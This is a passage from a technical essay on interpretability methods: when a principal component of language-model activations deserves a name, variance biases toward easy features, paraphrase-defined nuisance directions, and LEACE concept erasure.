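PCA had an easier task with the role vectors than in *AxBench*. Averaging had removed most of the variation within roles, and the researchers accepted whatever concept PC1 represented. In *AxBench*, PC1 had to match a concept chosen in advance, and there is no reason why "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" should be the main way texts about the bridge differ.

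### What a component needs before it gets a name

A component's name should still fit when the dataset changes. Testing this for the Assistant Axis means repeating the PCA on random halves of the role list, on professions alone, and on roles written by another team, then measuring the cosine similarity between the resulting PC1s. This test matters because when Hollowell used random subsets of emotions, the match between PC2 and arousal often disappeared.

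If two components both have a variance of 4, every direction in the plane containing them also has a variance of 4, so PCA's choice of axes in that plane is arbitrary. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues note that their largest eigenvalues are nearly identical, which makes individual components hard to trace across layers. When variances are this close, a researcher can describe the plane but has little basis for naming each axis.

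A causal test of a component's label should check a prediction that competing explanations don't make. If the top component in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat controls format, adding it to the activations for a question that the model normally answers directly should produce the stock opening. Adding it should not have this specific effect if the component matters only because removing it disturbs the model.

Random directions are the minimum control, but a weak one, as with the emotion subspaces. Lower-ranked components are a stricter control. If steering along PC2 of the role vectors made Qwen invent a human identity as often as steering along PC1 did, "Assistant" would be too specific a name for PC1.

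Once a component has suggested a concept, labels for it are usually easy to collect. Lu and colleagues needed PCA to notice that characters differed mainly in their distance from the Assistant. They could then generate default and role-played answers and take the difference between their average activations. The meaning of the resulting direction does not depend on which component explains the most variance.

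## Experiments in which content and nuisance are fixed in advance

There is no complete list of what a language model represents, so researchers can't check the name they give a component against one. If removing PC1 improves a benchmark score, they still don't know what else they removed. One solution is to decide beforehand what counts as content or nuisance. Researchers can train a small network on features they chose themselves, collect texts that differ only in ways they want to ignore, or label the property they want to remove. Farquhar and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind when they added random words to their prompts.

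### Features that a network computes equally well

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to predict several independent features of each input, with a separate output for each feature. All the features were therefore content. In nearly all the experiments, the networks learned every feature, predicting each with over 95% accuracy on new inputs.

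The simplest network was a plain stack of four hidden layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. It received a string of zeros and ones, most of them random. The easy feature was the value of one digit in the string, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. After training, the network output both features with perfect accuracy.

The researchers measured a feature's size by predicting each activation from the feature's value alone and computing the variance explained, as is done for an SAE's reconstruction. For a yes-or-no feature, the prediction is the average activation of all inputs with the same answer.

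*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. Both features have the same role there, since the output layer reads each of them in one linear step.

If the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one, its average activations for "yes" and "no" are about √10, or 3.2, times as far apart. The output layer can compensate with weights about three times as large for the hard feature, so the gap need not appear in the network's answers.

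The researchers confirmed by steering that both directions affect the network's answers. Adding or subtracting a large enough multiple of a feature's difference-of-means vector reversed the network's answer about that feature on every test input. The other answer didn't change, except when they pushed extremely hard along the hard feature's direction. Smaller pushes were enough to reverse the answer about the hard feature, even though its direction had a tenth of the variance.

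### Why the easy feature takes more variance

Learning order explains part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, yet that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When the network was trained on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still ended up with more variance.

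Another part comes from the intermediate steps in computing a hard feature. Suppose a network has to report whether exactly one of X and Y is 1. It can compute "at least one" and "both" in two separate units and subtract the second from the first. Both units are used only to produce the answer, but the answer explains a third of their variance, because they also distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1), which have the same answer. A different network could compute "X but not Y" and "Y but not X", and its units would not distinguish those two cases.

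Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured how much variance all the combinations of the hard feature's inputs explained together. This alone didn't close the gap. When they also trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance. So even in this experiment some of the content was unplanned, because the researchers chose the features but not the steps the network used to compute them.

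Among equally difficult features, those present in 10% of inputs also explained less variance than those present in 50%. The researchers attribute this to rarer features getting fewer training updates, but part of the difference follows from the earlier formula, f(1 − f)S². Under that formula, a feature present in 10% of inputs has 36% of the variance of an equally strong feature present in half of them.

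In small transformers trained on artificial sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun is the subject, accounted for more of the last layer's variance than features with two, such as whether that noun is plural. In a related task with strings of letters, features that the model had to output earlier also accounted for more variance than those it output later.

The bias towards easy features varies with the network, the images and the training method. Standard image networks favoured an object's colour, the easiest feature. ResNets, which add each block's output to a running activation much as transformers do, favoured its shape, even though they had learned colour first. When the images also contained irrelevant objects and each feature had only two possible answers, ResNets favoured colour and texture instead. In the simple network, combining the Adam training algorithm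 with moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, eventually gave the hard feature a slight lead.

These are small networks trained on labelled answers, so the tenfold figure shouldn't be applied to a language model. But in a language model too, a feature's variance can depend on when the model learned it, how common it is and how many values it has, even when its importance to the output is fixed.

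### Keeping the top components and deleting them

In one of the simple networks, keeping only the top two principal components (PCs) of the last hidden layer preserved perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. In plots of the components of networks trained on one hard feature and one easy one, the hard feature appeared in PC3. Each additional easy feature moved it down one component, to PC6 when there were four. In a network with thousands of features, some that matter could appear only in very low-ranked components.

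Deleting the top components had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell after fewer deletions on the easy feature than on the hard one. A researcher who deletes top components as nuisance would therefore remove the easy feature first, and might not notice if the benchmark depends only on the hard feature. The deletion may even appear to improve the results of a similarity measure.

The easy feature also distorts comparisons between networks. In Lampinen and colleagues' follow-up, a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. The 2024 experiments gave similar results with cosine distance, so ignoring the activations' lengths did not correct the distortion.

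Ignoring variance would not solve the problem. The simple network has two outputs, so its output layer can respond to only two of the 64 dimensions in the layer before, and the other 62 are irrelevant to behaviour, as the follow-up notes. Causal tests can also miss directions that matter, because researchers usually run them on directions that PCA or a similar method has already picked out. Steering would confirm that the easy direction matters, but nobody would steer along the hard one if the method had not picked it out.

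Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking whether the known directions account for all of it. In the simple network, the easy direction has no effect on the second output, so it cannot account for all of the network's behaviour. A language model does too many things for anyone to be sure that a similar check is complete.

### Nuisance defined by paraphrase

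Planting features requires training a new network. For an existing language model, researchers can instead define nuisance as any difference between its activations on two texts that mean the same thing.

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, fixed content and nuisance in advance using 1,400 groups of sentences. Each group has an anchor, such as a question about France's official language, along with 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences that mean something else. Ten of the sentences with other meanings stay close to the topic, such as a question about France's currency, and the other ten change the topic. The researchers used half of the variants to find directions and kept the rest for testing.

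1. Record the activation at the last token of each sentence and subtract the anchor's activation to get a difference Δz.
2. Average ΔzΔzᵀ over the paraphrases to get a matrix S_same, and over the sentences with other meanings to get S_diff.
3. Find the directions v with the largest ratio vᵀS_diff v / vᵀ(S_same + εI)v, where the small constant ε prevents division by zero.
4. Treat the space spanned by the top k directions (normally 32) as content, and everything perpendicular to it as nuisance.

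This is the mirror image of a contrast pair, whose two texts share most of their wording and differ in truth.

In the two-number example, with activations (10a, b), suppose a represents wording and b meaning. Half of paraphrases change a, so the average squared difference is 200 along the first axis and 0 along the second. Reversing the meaning also changes b every time, so the averages become 200 and 4. With ε = 1, the ratios are about 1 and 4, and the method keeps b even though a accounts for 99% of the variance. If a represents meaning and b wording, the ratios are 400 and 0.67 and the method keeps a, while PCA ranks the first axis highest in both cases.

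To test the split, Dasgupta and colleagues took the difference Δ between the average activations of two groups and measured how much of it the content directions miss:

E = ‖(I − UUᵀ)Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖².

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the content directions. E is 0 if the difference in meaning lies entirely within their span and 1 if it lies entirely outside. For one pair of groups in five models, E was between 0.001 and 0.014 at every layer after the embeddings. With the same number of PCA components instead, it was between 0.26 and 0.73.

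### Is the comparison with PCA fair?

PCA does not use information about which sentences are paraphrases, so much of the gap measures how much that information helps. Contrastive PCA is a better baseline because it uses the same information, finding the directions where S_diff − αS_same is largest. The table gives E in a Llama model as a percentage.

| Layer | PCA | Contrastive PCA | Ratio method |
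|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.2% | 3.2% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 55.8% | 6.8% | 0.50% |
| 8 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 0.85% |
| 12 | 95.7% | 5.9% | 0.53% |
| 16 | 96.9% | 1.5% | 0.47% |

Contrastive PCA misses less than 7% of the difference at every layer, so most of the improvement over PCA comes from using the pairs. The ratio method still misses only a third to a fourteenth as much as contrastive PCA.

The method is meant to find content directions that include differences in meaning and exclude differences in wording, but E measures only the first. A "content" space that included every direction would therefore score a perfect 0. A complete comparison would also give the share of paraphrase variation that falls inside the content directions.

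PCA's scores also seem inconsistent with the described set-up. Each group supplies 21 sentences for finding directions: the anchor, ten paraphrases and ten sentences with other meanings. Their activations can vary along at most 20 directions, so 32 principal components would cover all of that variation. The ratio method can find at most ten directions with a ratio above zero, all within the span of those 20. Its other 22 directions are arbitrary and should capture very little of Δ. PCA should therefore miss little more of Δ than the ratio method does, yet at layer 1 PCA reportedly misses 73% and the ratio method 0.25%. Perhaps the researchers pooled several groups or used fewer directions for this test.

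Two of the paper's tables also have a smaller inconsistency. They give the same PCA scores for Llama at layers 1 and 4, but different ones at layer 8 (52% and 89%) and layer 12 (59% and 96%). The hundredfold gap is weak evidence until someone reproduces it.

The ratio method's advantage was much smaller when the task was to identify which model a set of activations came from, which none of the methods was fitted to do. Average accuracy was 95% with the ratio method, 89% with contrastive PCA and 86% with PCA.

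### Does the model use the nuisance part?

Dasgupta and colleagues also replaced one part of the anchor's activation with the same part from another sentence in its group, then let the model continue. The table shows how much this changed the next-token prediction across nine models, measured by KL divergence.

| Part replaced | Donor is a paraphrase | Donor has another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.034–0.052 | 0.337–0.427 |
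| Nuisance | 0.118–0.149 | 0.109–0.138 |

As intended, replacing the content part changes the prediction much more when the replacement comes from a text with a different meaning than when it comes from a paraphrase. But replacing the nuisance part with a paraphrase's changes the prediction about three times as much as replacing the content part with a paraphrase's. The researchers suggest that the nuisance part still contains some meaning, which is plausible because it includes all but 32 of the model's several thousand dimensions.

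But wording alone may explain the effect. Some of the paraphrases turn a question into an instruction or a casual sentence into a formal one, and a language model needs such details to predict what comes next. Like word frequency, such variation can be content for the model even if it is a nuisance when comparing meanings.

The method also depends heavily on how the pairs are written. If the paraphrases vary in formality, the method treats formality as nuisance, which would ruin a study of politeness. If the sentences with other meanings tend to be longer than the paraphrases, it may treat length as content. Researchers who use neutral text as a reference have to trust their examples in the same way. The paired method also needs 40 variants for each anchor, and the resulting directions apply only to sentences close to that anchor.

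### Erasing a labelled property

If researchers can name and label the nuisance, they can remove it without looking at variance. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict a property better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. They measure success by the classifier's average loss, for any convex loss function. This loss can't be lower than it would be if every activation sat at its class average, so when the class averages coincide, the classifier can't beat a constant guess.

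To remove a two-class property, it is therefore enough to delete the difference δ between the class averages. Many transformations do this, including simply projecting δ out. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the mean squared distance. For two classes, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix. The fraction estimates how much of δ to subtract from each activation, and Σ⁻¹ keeps unrelated variation from inflating that estimate.

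Suppose activations are (10a + b, b), with a and b independent and each +1 or −1, and the researcher wants to remove b. The class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so δ = (2, 2). The three methods give very different results:

- Projecting out δ leaves (5a, −5a). This removes b but also half of the variance due to a, and the mean squared change is 52.
- LEACE subtracts b · (1, 1) and leaves (10a, 0). This removes b completely and keeps all of a, with a mean squared change of 2.
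- Projecting out PC1, which lies almost exactly along the first axis, removes nearly all of a and leaves b easy to read.

If the researcher had labelled a instead, LEACE would have removed the dominant direction. The labels determine which direction LEACE removes, regardless of its variance.

The guarantee covers average loss, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes better than chance. For example, if one class always scores 0 and the other scores 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.75. A nonlinear classifier may recover even more. Averages that are equal overall can also differ within categories of a task, since a property might raise a score in one category and lower it in another, and the two effects cancel.

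Erasing a property also removes part of anything correlated with it. Suppose activations have two coordinates, y and z, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. LEACE erases z by mapping (y, z) to (y − 0.6z, 0), which also removes 36% of the variance along y. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a later method called SPLINCE erases the property while preserving the covariance between the activations and a task label. This protects the task but requires task labels as well.

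Other erasers train classifiers. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as training a linear classifier to recover the property and a transformation, limited to a few directions, to prevent that recovery.

LEACE can also test whether a model uses a property. Belrose and colleagues applied it to the activations at each layer of a language model in turn to estimate how much the model relies on part-of-speech information. Applying it at every layer is sensible because later layers might otherwise rebuild the property from nonlinear traces or from other tokens.

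The main drawback is the need for labels, although LEACE uses them only to compute the class averages. The formula removes δ whatever matrix is used for Σ, so a researcher could estimate Σ from plentiful unlabelled text, and a poor estimate would only make the change larger than necessary. Knowing what to label is harder. Removing directions by variance appeals to researchers partly because it can catch confounds they haven't thought of, but it guarantees nothing about any particular property.

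A researcher can combine the two approaches to investigate a dominant component. If they suspect that PC1 of some neutral texts reflects length, they can label the texts as short or long, erase that property with LEACE, and repeat the measurement that PC1 had distorted. If the distortion remains, PC1 must reflect something besides what the length labels capture linearly.
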